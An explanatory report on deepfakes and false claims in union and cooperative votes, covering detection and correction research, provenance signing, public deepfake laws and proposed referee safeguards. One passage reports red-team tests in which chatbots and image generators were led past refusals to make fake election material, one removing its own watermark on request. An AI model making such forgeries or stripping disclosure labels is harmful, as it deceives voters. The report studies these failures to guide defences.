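Researchers need a study of real internal votes that measures the effect of particular false claims. They can't ethically spread lies before a binding vote, but they could vary how quickly voters receive a correction. Before a national ratification vote, a large union could agree that whenever a serious falsehood appeared, its election office would send corrections to the locals in random order, some that evening and others the next day. If the office couldn't reach everyone at once anyway, a random order would be a fair way to decide who heard first.

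The researchers would assign whole locals to the early or late group, because members who received the correction would tell their coworkers. When the contract was announced, they would ask a sample of members how they meant to vote, as the Getman team did. Counting the two groups' ballots separately would give them real votes instead of people's recollections, without revealing how any individual voted.

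Researchers would also have to ask members whether they had heard the claim and believed it. If members who received the correction voted the same way as those who didn't, the claim might have had no influence, or the correction might not have worked.

The study would need about 4,400 voters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in an evenly divided vote, and more if researchers assigned whole locals to groups. Even a month of Board elections at the June 2026 rate would barely supply that many. Detecting a one-point difference would take nine times as many voters. Asking voters beforehand how they intend to vote would reduce these numbers somewhat, and a national union could supply the remaining voters by repeating the study over several contracts.

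If ordinary false claims shift the vote by less than a point, the *Midland* majority would have been right about most elections. An effect of three points or more would give the supporters of *Hollywood Ceramics* the evidence they lacked in 1978. The researchers should also record whether each claim was signed or forged, because the forgery exception is based on the assumption that voters discount a signed lie more than a forged one. Neither the Getman team nor the chatbot researchers compared the two.

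## Can voters recognize synthetic media, and do warnings and corrections work?

The *Midland* majority assumed that employees recognize propaganda, and the forgery exception covers only forgeries that keep them from recognizing it. The rule and its exception therefore both depend on how often people notice a fake. Noticing may not be enough to protect voters, because they can still believe part of a recording after learning that it is fake.

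### Telling real from fake

People can sort real faces and voices from recent AI-generated ones somewhat better than chance, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*. As the title suggests, being good at one doesn't make a person good at the other. A shop steward who is good at spotting fake photographs may be no better than anyone else at judging a voice message.

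Still images seem to be harder for people to judge than video. *Is this real?* (2026) compared people with a detection algorithm. People did better than the algorithm on video, and those with stronger analytical thinking and internet skills did best. With images, people had little confidence in their answers and tended to accept fakes as real, so voters may not spot an invented coworker's portrait on a leaflet. The algorithm did better than people on images, but it tended to label genuine videos as fake.

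Detection was worse in some other studies. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) filmed an actor in a bar and swapped his face for another man's. In 2023 they showed some people the genuine video and others the deepfake, without warning them. On a scale from −3 (definitely not a deepfake) to +3 (definitely a deepfake), viewers gave the genuine video an average of 0.33 and the fake one 0.27. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, reports an older British experiment in which 21.6% of participants picked out the one deepfake among five videos, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People who watched only authentic videos reported something odd almost as often as those whose set included a fake.

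False alarms like these matter because most of the recordings voters receive are genuine. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people detected fake speech in a standard accent with about 70% accuracy. Suppose a union member hears 20 voice messages during a campaign, one of them cloned, and has a 70% chance of judging each one correctly. She will probably catch the clone, but on average she will also suspect nearly six of the 19 genuine messages, so about nine in ten of her suspicions will be wrong.

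Synthetic text has no odd blink or flat vowel to reveal that it is fake. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 news stories for small and medium-sized outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who said the stories seemed authentic enough that legitimate outlets were publishing them. If editors accept articles from reporters who don't exist, a driver could understandably believe a three-sentence message that appears to come from a colleague at another depot.

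### People the voters know

Voters in a small organization usually know the person whose voice a forger would copy, but the studies by Clark and Lewandowsky and by Spearing's team both used fictional people. Familiarity could make a fake easier or harder to detect. A member who has sat through twenty meetings with her negotiator might notice that the rhythm of a fake voice is wrong, or she might think she recognizes him and stop listening critically.

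A union member knows what her negotiator thinks of a contract, and Spearing and colleagues suggest that warnings may work better when a fake plainly contradicts what a well-known person has said or done before. But Clark and Lewandowsky cite research in which people were less likely to spot a deepfake if they agreed with its content. If so, a member who already dislikes a contract is most likely to accept a clip of the negotiator criticizing it. The SAG-AFTRA fake of Crabtree-Ireland confused people even though he had been campaigning publicly for a yes vote.

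Accent may also matter. Spearing's team made two versions of a deepfake in which a woman accuses a politician of a crime, one with a British accent and one with an Indian accent. British participants found the Indian-accented version more reliable and less likely to be fake, the opposite of what the team expected. This may be because people hear flaws more easily in an accent they know well, though the researchers offer only tentative support for that explanation. If it is right, workers would be easier to fool with a clone of an organizer whose accent is unfamiliar to them.

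People in experiments often miss fakes even when asked to look for them. This makes it risky to extend the reasoning in the Hazleton memo case, in which the judges thought readers could have spotted a crude forgery. A regional director should be slow to assume that a reasonable employee, glancing at a phone between shifts, would have noticed a slight mismatch between a speaker's lips and his words.

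### Video compared with text

Deepfake video may be no more believable than the same lie in writing. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) worked with industry partners and a professional actor to make deepfakes of invented political scandals, then compared them with audio and text versions of the same falsehoods. More than 40% of a representative American sample believed the deepfakes, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a summary from Lucas's university, WashU. The audio recordings and written headlines convinced people about as often. The videos made people think worse of the politician, but so did other fake news and attack ads.

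This comparison is more useful than most research on deepfakes. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025), a review of the experiments, criticizes many of them for not comparing deepfakes with anything else, such as false text. Without such a comparison, a study can show that a deepfake misled people but not that the technology made any difference. The main weakness of the Barari team's result is its age. They had circulated a version by 2021, so they must have used cruder tools than forgers have today.

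The finding means that written fakes are also quite convincing, and a figure above 40% would be alarming in a vote that two people could decide. It also gives an organization little reason to write a rule that covers only video. However, the written version was a headline, which readers would have taken as news. Nobody saw the claim in a leaflet signed by the politician's opponent, so the experiment didn't test the assumption in *Midland* that voters discount a lie when they know which side is telling it.

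A deepfake can also make people unsure without convincing them. *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, written for Good Authority by the researchers themselves, describes an early experiment in which some people watched clips of a fake Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump, and others watched the full video, which reveals the trick. The deceptive clips were no more likely to persuade people that Obama had said it, but they left more people unsure. In an internal vote, a member who no longer knows what her own negotiator recommends might vote no to be safe, or not vote at all.

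### When people know that a video is fake

Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether people disregard a video after being told it is a deepfake. In their second experiment, 275 Americans read about John Carter, a fictional local official, and watched a minute of apparently secret footage in which he admitted taking a bribe. Some saw the genuine video, others saw the deepfake, and a control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

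Before the video, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist. Others read a specific warning that the video was a deepfake, even if they were about to watch the genuine version. The researchers then asked whether Carter was guilty and why. The table gives the share of each group who thought he was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
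|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Genuine | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Control (words covered) | 10.4% | – | – |

The specific warning helped a good deal, but nearly half of the people who received it still relied on the deepfake. Some of them presumably didn't believe the warning, but 45% of people who had seen a warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it. That figure was 54% in the first experiment and 50% in the third, which used a newer AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat.

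I would not expect exactly half of a union's members to behave this way.

Carter and his story were invented, so participants had no other information about him and may have treated the video as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. When a real treasurer is accused of taking a bribe, members can check the treasurer's record and accounts and ask colleagues. The groups in the table were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

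Spearing's team found the same pattern with much larger groups. In each of two experiments, 1,250 British participants read about a hit-and-run accident. All except a control group then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A warning made people less likely to blame him, but they still blamed him more than the control group did. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. Together, the warning and this information removed only about half of the video's effect.

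The warning had a larger effect when the introduction described the witness as a respected local doctor. That is mildly encouraging for internal votes, because a forger would usually imitate someone the members trust.

A correction may fail partly because it leaves a gap in the story, such as who was driving if the politician wasn't. Spearing and colleagues discuss the theory that people keep using a false explanation until they have a better one, although their experiments didn't test it. The theory suggests that a negotiator whose voice was cloned to condemn the pension terms should deny saying it and also explain what the terms are and why he accepted them.

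### What warnings and labels cost

The general warning made Clark and Lewandowsky's participants no more likely to say that the deepfake was fake, but it made them less willing to find Carter guilty. It also made the genuine confession less persuasive, lowering the average rating of his guilt from 2.18 to 1.49 on the seven-point scale. The drop was larger for the deepfake, from 2.14 to 0.73, but the groups were so small that the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

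Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings. That is sensible advice for a union or a residents' association, where genuine recordings will nearly always outnumber fakes.

General warnings may not offer much protection. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* covers experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which media literacy warnings made almost no difference. Barari and colleagues found that broad political and digital literacy protected people better than short prompts did. An organization can't teach that literacy in a three-week campaign, but it could start between votes.

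In research cited by Spearing and colleagues, people who saw labels on some false items assumed that everything unlabeled was accurate. In other studies, warnings about AI lowered trust in both true and false information. In Spearing and colleagues' own second experiment, people who had received the warning also put less trust in the separate voiceover that introduced the witness.

Labels in real campaigns are probably less effective than the ones in these experiments. Spearing's participants had to look at the warning for at least five seconds before the video began, whereas the SAG-AFTRA fake carried its disclosure in a caption that many members never read. A wrong label can also lead people to discount genuine evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely told people that Carter's genuine confession was a deepfake, the share who relied on it fell from 90% to 66%, so an election committee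 should confirm that a recording is fake before labeling it as one.

### Corrections and the calendar

In the American and Dutch experiments that PsyPost describes, fact-checks made people less likely to believe the deepfakes but did nothing to repair the politicians' reputations. That damage largely faded on its own within a week.

Corrections may therefore work better in contract votes than in officer elections. In a contract vote, the damage often comes from a particular false belief, such as the belief that the deal ends overtime pay, and a correction can address that directly. In an officer election, a candidate may still seem slightly tainted even after everyone agrees that a recording was fake. No one has compared the two kinds of vote, so this is only a reasonable guess.

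If a fake appears ten days before the ballots go out, much of the ill feeling it causes may be gone by the time members vote. If it appears the night before, even a fast correction will reach people who are still angry or suspicious. Because these feelings fade, a late rerun of the vote is also fairer than it might seem, provided that voters have learned the recording was fake.

### Dismissing a genuine recording

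The political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals in which one of four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most read about the scandal, and the rest watched it on video. Some then read a statement from the politician dismissing the story as misinformation. Others saw no reply or, in some of the text experiments, read an apology.

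When a scandal was reported in writing, the politician gained more support by claiming it was fake than by apologizing or keeping quiet. This claim mostly failed against video, although in one experiment there were signs that it could work if the politician also accused opponents of a smear. In a separate experiment, a fact-check removed the benefit.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, doubted that video was so safe from false claims of fakery, partly because half of the earlier videos were already somewhat familiar to participants. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and told them that the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants who then read a false claim that the video was a deepfake rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and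 4.07 out of 7, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read an apology.

An apology for being drunk at work is also a confession, and the researchers' analysis suggests that the confession accounts for much of this seemingly large dividend. The false claim had a total effect of 1.22 points, only 0.20 of which came through a stronger belief that the video was fake. The experiment shows that lying can work better than apologizing. Because nobody saw the video without a reply, it can't show whether lying also works better than silence, which is the comparison that Schiff and her colleagues made for video.

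A warehouse manager who really did threaten to close the site would probably struggle to convince most workers that a clear video of the threat was fake. He would find it easier to dismiss a leaked email or a screenshot of a text message. Much of the evidence in workplace disputes is text of this kind, and anyone can now plausibly say that a chatbot wrote it. The fact-check result offers some hope, but somebody neutral has to check the evidence before the vote.

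### Asking a chatbot

Tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, suggest that election committees shouldn't advise members to ask a chatbot about clips they doubt.

The center ran its main study between February and August 2026. Ahmed, who worked on it, writes that six chatbots all refused to endorse false claims about American elections, even under pressure. They were less reliable on details. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, an interview with Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the report, Hendrix (2026) quotes its finding that half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation.

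The researchers then got every AI tool they tested to make false election material. The results included a person stuffing a drop box with ballots, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a government memo on official-looking letterhead. Ahmed's examples involve ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Runway. Some refusals were easy to get around. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a watermark labeling it fictional, but a faster version removed the watermark on request. Runway replaced the ballots in one picture with ordinary mail, and Gemini put the ballots back.

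Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that when the center repeated its tests on six image generators in October, only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT now answered such requests with cartoons. Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April, and Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark. The requests concerned public elections, for which companies at least have written policies. A request for a notice from a housing cooperative's election committee would look much less suspicious.

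The researchers also showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had made themselves. Norden told Hendrix that the chatbots were "uniformly bad" and sometimes gave a picture a false history, crediting it to a real photographer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, had a similar experience in 2026, when Grok described an AI image of burning ambulances as showing a real arson attack.

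To make detection easier, a California law that took effect on 2 August 2026 requires large AI providers to put machine-readable marks in the images they generate and to offer the public a free detection tool. The Brennan Center's *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026) reports that most chatbots still didn't look for these marks in October. Norden said that Gemini was the only chatbot his team found reading this data after the law took effect. Its answers improved, and it told users that the data alone wasn't conclusive.

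The companies' dedicated detectors are also incomplete. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes an August survey of 13 companies by Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS. The researchers found no dedicated public detector for seven of the companies. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognized every image from its own generator.

Each of these detectors looks for its own company's output. A positive result is therefore good evidence that an image is synthetic, but a negative result is very weak evidence that it is real, because the forger may have used another tool. A member could easily take "no sign of AI" as proof that a recording is real.

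Chatbots are more useful for questions whose answers are already public. They did well on election conspiracy theories partly because people have been debunking the same ones for years. A worker who asks whether the NLRB takes sides in union votes will probably get a correct reply, since the Board has published the answer many times. But only her negotiator and the people around him can tell her whether he recorded a message last night.

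### Each measure on its own

None of these experiments took place during a vote inside an organization. The participants had no contract, job or home at stake, and most answered within minutes of seeing the material. A large union could directly test at least one measure by sending corrections to a random sample of members during a ratification vote.

| Measure | What it does | How long the effect lasts | Main drawback |
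|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving voters to spot fakes | Catches some, with results from near chance to moderately good | Likely to weaken as the tools improve | Voters also suspect genuine material |
| General warning about deepfakes | Reduced belief in a fake confession in one experiment; almost no effect in others | Clark and Lewandowsky measured it only minutes later | Weakens genuine recordings too |
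| Specific warning before viewing | Cut reliance on a deepfake from about 87% to about half | Measured only minutes later | Someone must find the fake first; a mistaken warning discredits real evidence |
| Fact-check of a fake | Reduces belief but doesn't repair a reputation | Unclear; the bad feeling itself mostly faded within a week | May arrive after people have voted |
| Fact-check of a false cry of "fake" | Removed the liar's advantage in one experiment | Unclear | Needs a checker whom both sides trust |
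| Asking a chatbot or detector | Can confirm some synthetic images | Depends on which generators and detectors are in use | A negative result gives false reassurance |

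## Safeguards an organization can run before, during and after a vote

A fact-check helps only if someone both sides trust can finish it before people vote, and officials have rarely been that quick. The Board can take months to resolve an objection. Even the UAW's monitor, who worked fast, needed 19 days to deal with the picture of Will Lehman, and a ratification vote may be over in three weeks.

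Much of that time goes to hard questions, such as whether a claim was misleading enough to matter or how many voters it swayed. Asking a negotiator whether she recorded a message takes only one phone call. An organization that wants same-day rulings should therefore limit its referee to checking who a message came from and whether it describes the voting process correctly, and leave the campaigns to argue over whether everything else is true.

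### The official channel

Before campaigning starts, the organization names one place, such as a web page with a matching phone line, where it will post every notice about dates, deadlines and voting methods. It prints the address on the ballot mailing and announces that no change counts until it appears there, so a member who gets a text about a new deadline knows where to check it.

Officers who run the channel may campaign through it, as Beachwalk's board did. The organization can reduce that risk by giving the referee control of the page on procedure and authenticity, and giving each side equal space for its arguments on a separate page.

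Under the rules of the Office of the Election Supervisor for the International Brotherhood of Teamsters, the union had to get the supervisor's approval for every publication it paid for between August and November 2026 before members received it. He could check publications only against the rules on neutral coverage and union resources, and he could not alter the candidates' own material. Advance review therefore applied to the people with the most power to misuse union publications, but not to their challengers.

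### What a signed file proves

A *provenance record* is signed data attached to a file. The best-known standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a union signs a notice of the ballot deadline, for example, its software first computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters one letter of the notice. The software then writes a statement containing the hash and other details, such as when the union made the file and what edits followed, and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. An attached certificate links the matching public key to the union's name.

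A recipient's software recomputes the file's hash, compares it with the one in the statement, and uses the public key to check the signature. If both checks pass, nobody has altered the file since the holder of the private key signed it. If the certificate came from a reputable issuer, that holder was probably the union.

A digital signature doesn't prove that the signed content is true. A union president can sign a false statement, and somebody can play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker into a device that signs whatever it records. The editing history is also the signer's own account, and so is the date unless an independent timestamping service has confirmed it.

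The lack of a signed provenance record is very weak evidence that a recording is fake. Most people's voice messages never had one, apps often strip it when they compress a file, and a forger can delete it. If 95% of genuine clips and all fakes arrive without a record, a missing record raises the odds that a clip is fake by only about 5%. An officer embarrassed by a genuine recording may still point to the missing signature, so the rules should state in advance that it will not be treated as evidence of forgery.

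An organization can digitally sign all of its notices, so an unsigned notice of a new deadline is a good reason to check the official page. Few members will inspect a certificate, though, so for most people the page matters more than the signature. The referee should hold the signing key and use it only for notices about procedure and authenticity. Otherwise, officers could put an official signature on campaign material.

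### Public-election laws as models and warnings

*Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* (Roth and Gotsis, 2026) describes two offenses that New South Wales, Australia, created in March 2026. During an election period, people may not publish AI-generated electoral material that shows a real person doing something they didn't do, unless that person consented in writing. They also may not publish AI-generated depictions of realistic but invented people, events or places, unless a statement discloses that the material is digitally generated. An individual can get six months in jail for either offense. People have a defense if they had no part in deciding the content and could not reasonably have known that it broke the law.

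This division suits internal votes. The first offense would cover an AI clone of a negotiator, and the second would cover a testimonial from a coworker who doesn't exist. The law's main weakness is its treatment of satire. It exempts cartoons and animated drawings, but the first offense seems to cover realistic parody even when labeled. The government rejected the opposition's proposal for a defense of substantial truth or fair comment. No state election has been held under the law yet, and the next is due in 2027.

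South Korea has stricter rules, banning realistic AI-generated campaign material for 90 days before an election and requiring labels at other times, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). By two weeks before the local elections of 3 June 2026, the election commission had requested the deletion of 8,832 posts. It had taken stronger steps 35 times, filing two criminal complaints, requesting one investigation and issuing 32 warnings. The commission had a 440-member team, but its officials still struggled to find material in closed group chats. They also faced complaints from people who said they had made their posts simply as fans.

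A 90-day ban would cover the whole of most contract votes and catch a lot of harmless material. Roth and Gotsis cite a study of about 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election, in which 78% relied on things like humor and flattery instead of deception. An internal referee with no staff shouldn't spend a contract vote reviewing that kind of material.

California's AB 2839 failed in court. It covered realistic fakes that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and some about ballots and election officials. It also required satire to carry a disclaimer. Christopher Kohls challenged the law after making a parody of Kamala Harris with an AI version of her voice. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court, E.D. California, 2025), Judge John Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but found that it had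 less restrictive ways to do so. Mendez also thought the required disclaimers would "kill the joke", according to an account by Kohls's lawyers, *Kohls v. Bonta* (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2024).

Mendez objected that the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one, and that it let anyone who received a fake sue, which invited malicious lawsuits. He suggested that California could instead have let only the harmed candidates sue, or covered only demonstrable falsehoods about matters like the time and place of voting. An organization can use both ideas. Anyone should be able to report a false voting instruction, but only the person depicted should be able to complain of impersonation. If a testimonial seems to come from an invented member, the opposing campaign should be able to ask the publisher to prove to the referee that the member exists.

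Three candidates in Montana used a deepfake law against a political committee that had criticized them. The committee had sent out flyers that added pride flags and preferred pronouns to candidates' photographs, and the three complained to the state's campaign regulator, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. One complaint is dated 20 April 2026. By a court hearing in late August, the regulator had decided that the flyers were satire and needed no disclaimer, KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* reports. In September, a federal judge, Susan Watters, blocked the state from enforcing the law against the committee (Lutey 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*). The regulator's decision was sensible, but four months would be far too long to wait in an internal vote.

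A federal judge also rejected Hawaii's law in January 2026. She feared that enforcement would depend on officials' "value judgments and biases", according to The Washington Times (2026). A union referee would have the same problem if the union's rule banned only fakes that were "harmful to the union". The referee should have to decide only whether the person shown really said what was attributed to them.

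### Why a private body has more room

The First Amendment restrains governments, so Mendez required California to use the least restrictive means when it restricted political speech. Courts don't apply that test to a private union or cooperative, which can ask its members to accept a rule as a condition of membership.

Other laws still limit what an organization can do. The 1959 Act protects a union member's right to express views on contracts as well as candidates, and California's associations may not edit what members submit. An employer can't simply impose an AI rule on workers who are organizing, because federal labor law protects their campaigning. If the Board itself adopted a broad ban, a government agency would be restricting speech, and opponents would cite *Kohls*.

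Within those limits, an organization could bar anyone from publishing, or knowingly passing on, realistic material that falsely presents a real person or office as its speaker. *Prohibiting AI Election Interference* (Balderree, 2026), a proposal to Utah's legislature, offers a useful standard, that a fake must be so realistic that "a reasonable person would believe it is real". The proposed ban covers only AI-made fakes, and only in the 45 days before an election or nominating convention. A union has no reason to exempt fakes made by a human mimic, and its rule can run from the announcement of the vote until the result is final. Consent should cover the actual words, so that a signed photo waiver like April Perez's doesn't authorize an invented speech.

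Organizations should require labels only on realistic AI-generated scenes and voices. If the rule also covered AI-drafted or AI-translated text, officers could use a missing label to disqualify a challenger who had only used AI to translate her leaflet into Spanish. The first penalty should be an order to add the label or withdraw the material. Manitoba's law on election deepfakes works this way, according to Roth and Gotsis. The elections commissioner can issue a stop notice, and anyone who ignores it risks a fine of up to $20,000 a day.

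### Choosing a referee

Many unions already hire outsiders to run the count. Integrity Voting Systems, an election service, certified SAG-AFTRA's vote on the 2025 commercials contract (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). A retired judge or labor arbitrator may be better than an election service at ruling on a suspicious recording outside office hours. A small cooperative could ask the secretary of another cooperative to be on call to do this.

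Officers could choose a friend as referee, or hint that future work depends on a favorable decision. To prevent this, the two campaigns can take turns striking names from a list until one remains, as unions and employers often do to choose an arbitrator. The organization should pay the fee in advance and give up the power to dismiss the referee until the result is final. It should also have a deputy referee, since fakes can arrive at night.

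### While voting is open

Members need one address and one phone number for complaints, and they should forward the message itself, with the time and sender. Forwarded messages also let the referee see what is circulating in closed chats, since both campaigns probably have supporters in them. A campaign that learns of a fake should have to report it within a day, so that it can't save the complaint until it has lost. The Teamsters' rules similarly allow only two working days to protest about a union publication.

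A campaign could try to overwhelm the referee with complaints on the last day. She can handle complaints about false voting instructions first and impersonation second, and send all others straight to the right of reply without ruling on them. Each campaign could also get three urgent complaints, with only rejected ones counting toward the limit.

To check a recording, the referee calls the person it depicts, using a phone number she collected before the campaign. The two should also agree on a code word, since the person's voice is easy to clone. The person then signs a statement saying whether the recording is genuine, fabricated or edited.

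Incumbents could abuse this process, because a president caught on tape can sign a false denial. The referee should therefore ask the publisher for the original file and allow a whistleblower to supply it in confidence. Until she has evidence beyond the denial, she should tell voters only that the president denies making the recording. The rules should also make a knowingly false denial grounds for removal from office, which won't prevent every false denial but makes one much riskier.

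Reaching voters is more urgent than removing the fake. Crabtree-Ireland called the pursuit of copies "a game of whack-a-mole", and a private organization can't force a platform to act. Even California failed to do so, because Mendez ruled that a federal statute, Section 230, overrode the state's companion law requiring large platforms to block deceptive election material, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*.

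Within hours, the referee should send every voter a single message containing her finding and a short reply from each side. Officers might use a correction as an extra campaign mailing, so she should write the finding herself and set the same word limit for both replies.

She also needs the power to extend voting when a correction can't reach people in time. A side that expects to lose might plant a fake to gain a few more days. The organization can discourage this by allowing only one extension of a fixed length, such as 24 hours, and hiding the running totals from everyone. An online system can also let members change their votes until voting closes, as shareholders can with proxies. The system must then keep each voter linked to their ballot until voting ends, so the outside service should hold that data instead of the union.

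### Evidence, proof and the threshold for a rerun

The referee should keep the original message, because a screenshot loses most of the technical detail. She can send both campaigns the file's hash, so neither can later claim that somebody swapped the file. She should also ask the platform or phone company to preserve its records, even if it won't release them without a subpoena. Officers could use this material to find out who criticizes them in private chats, so only the referee should hold it, and she should delete it once the deadline for challenges has passed, unless the law requires the organization to keep it longer.

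The standard of proof should depend on the decision's consequences. A credible denial is enough for the referee to issue a notice reporting it, because she can update the notice the next day. She should order a rerun only if the side requesting it persuades her that the recording is more likely fabricated than genuine. A bare denial shouldn't be enough, because an officer could then overturn a vote by calling a genuine recording fake when its source was afraid to come forward. Expulsion calls for clear and convincing evidence.

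A rerun should also require a version of the outcome test. The organization could order one if a fixed share of the people who voted after the fake appeared could change the result by switching sides. Ten percent would be generous to the losing side. Any figure is partly arbitrary, but the organization must choose one before anyone knows whom it will help. It should allow only one rerun, so that leaders can't repeat the vote until they win.

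### A cloned negotiator, 36 hours before the close

A local union's 1,200 members are voting online on a contract. Voting closes at 8 p.m. on Friday. At 8 a.m. on Thursday, every member gets a voice message from an unknown number. A voice that sounds like the chief negotiator's says that the employer changed the pension terms at a meeting the night before, and that members should vote no. About 500 members have already voted.

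At 8:20 a shop steward forwards the message to the referee, who saves the original and sends its hash to both campaigns. By 8:45 the referee has reached the negotiator, who gives the code word and signs a denial. The referee spends the next hour checking the story about the meeting. The employer confirms that no meeting took place, as do two other members of the bargaining team, one of whom opposes the contract.

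At 9:50 she texts all 1,200 members that the negotiator did not record the message and that there was no meeting, and reminds them that they can change their votes. About 60 people have voted since the fake arrived. At noon she sends two replies of 150 words each. In one, the negotiator explains the pension terms and why she accepted them. In the other, the no campaign denies any part in the recording and repeats its case against the contract.

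At 6 p.m. the union's president emails members about "the opposition's deepfake", although nobody knows who made it. The referee orders him to retract the accusation, and he does so at 7:30. On Friday morning the referee repeats her finding for people who worked overnight. She doesn't extend the vote, because members have had more than a day to hear the correction.

The contract fails by 470 votes to 430. If 21 no voters had voted yes, it would have passed by 451 to 449. Federal rules on officer elections don't apply, so the decision depends on which approach the union's own rules take.

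| Approach | Before voting closes | With a 40-vote margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge campaign claims | No ruling; the other side is expected to reply | Probably no rerun, because there was time for an effective reply; a rerun would be likely if the denial had come an hour before the close |
| Trust voters | The negotiator issues her own denial | Result stands |
| Bar forgeries | No ruling under the Board's version | Rerun likely if the no campaign made the recording; doubtful if the forger stays anonymous |
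| Police conduct and access | Both sides can reach members by email | Result stands unless someone used union money, made threats or denied access |
| The safeguards above, with a 10% threshold | Same-day finding and replies | Rerun |

Four hundred people voted after the fake appeared, so the 10% threshold allows for 40 switched votes, and 21 would have been enough to change the result. A 5% threshold would allow for only 20, which would produce a tie, and the contract would still fail.

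The voting service may be able to offer better evidence. After the close, it could count the ballots cast before the message separately from those cast afterward, without revealing how any individual voted. Suppose the earlier ballots split 260 to 240 in favor and the later ones 230 to 170 against. Support fell from 52% to 42.5%, a bigger drop than chance would normally produce. If the later voters had split like the earlier ones, the contract would have passed by about 36 votes. The fake may not explain the whole drop, because people who vote late may have had more doubts all along. But it plausibly changed the 21 votes needed to reverse the result, so a second vote is reasonable.

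If the contract had instead passed by 40 votes, the no campaign might argue that the fake had provoked a backlash against it. The referee should refuse a rerun because the recording urged people to vote no. Otherwise, a campaign that expected to lose could release a clumsy fake in its own favor and use it to demand another vote.
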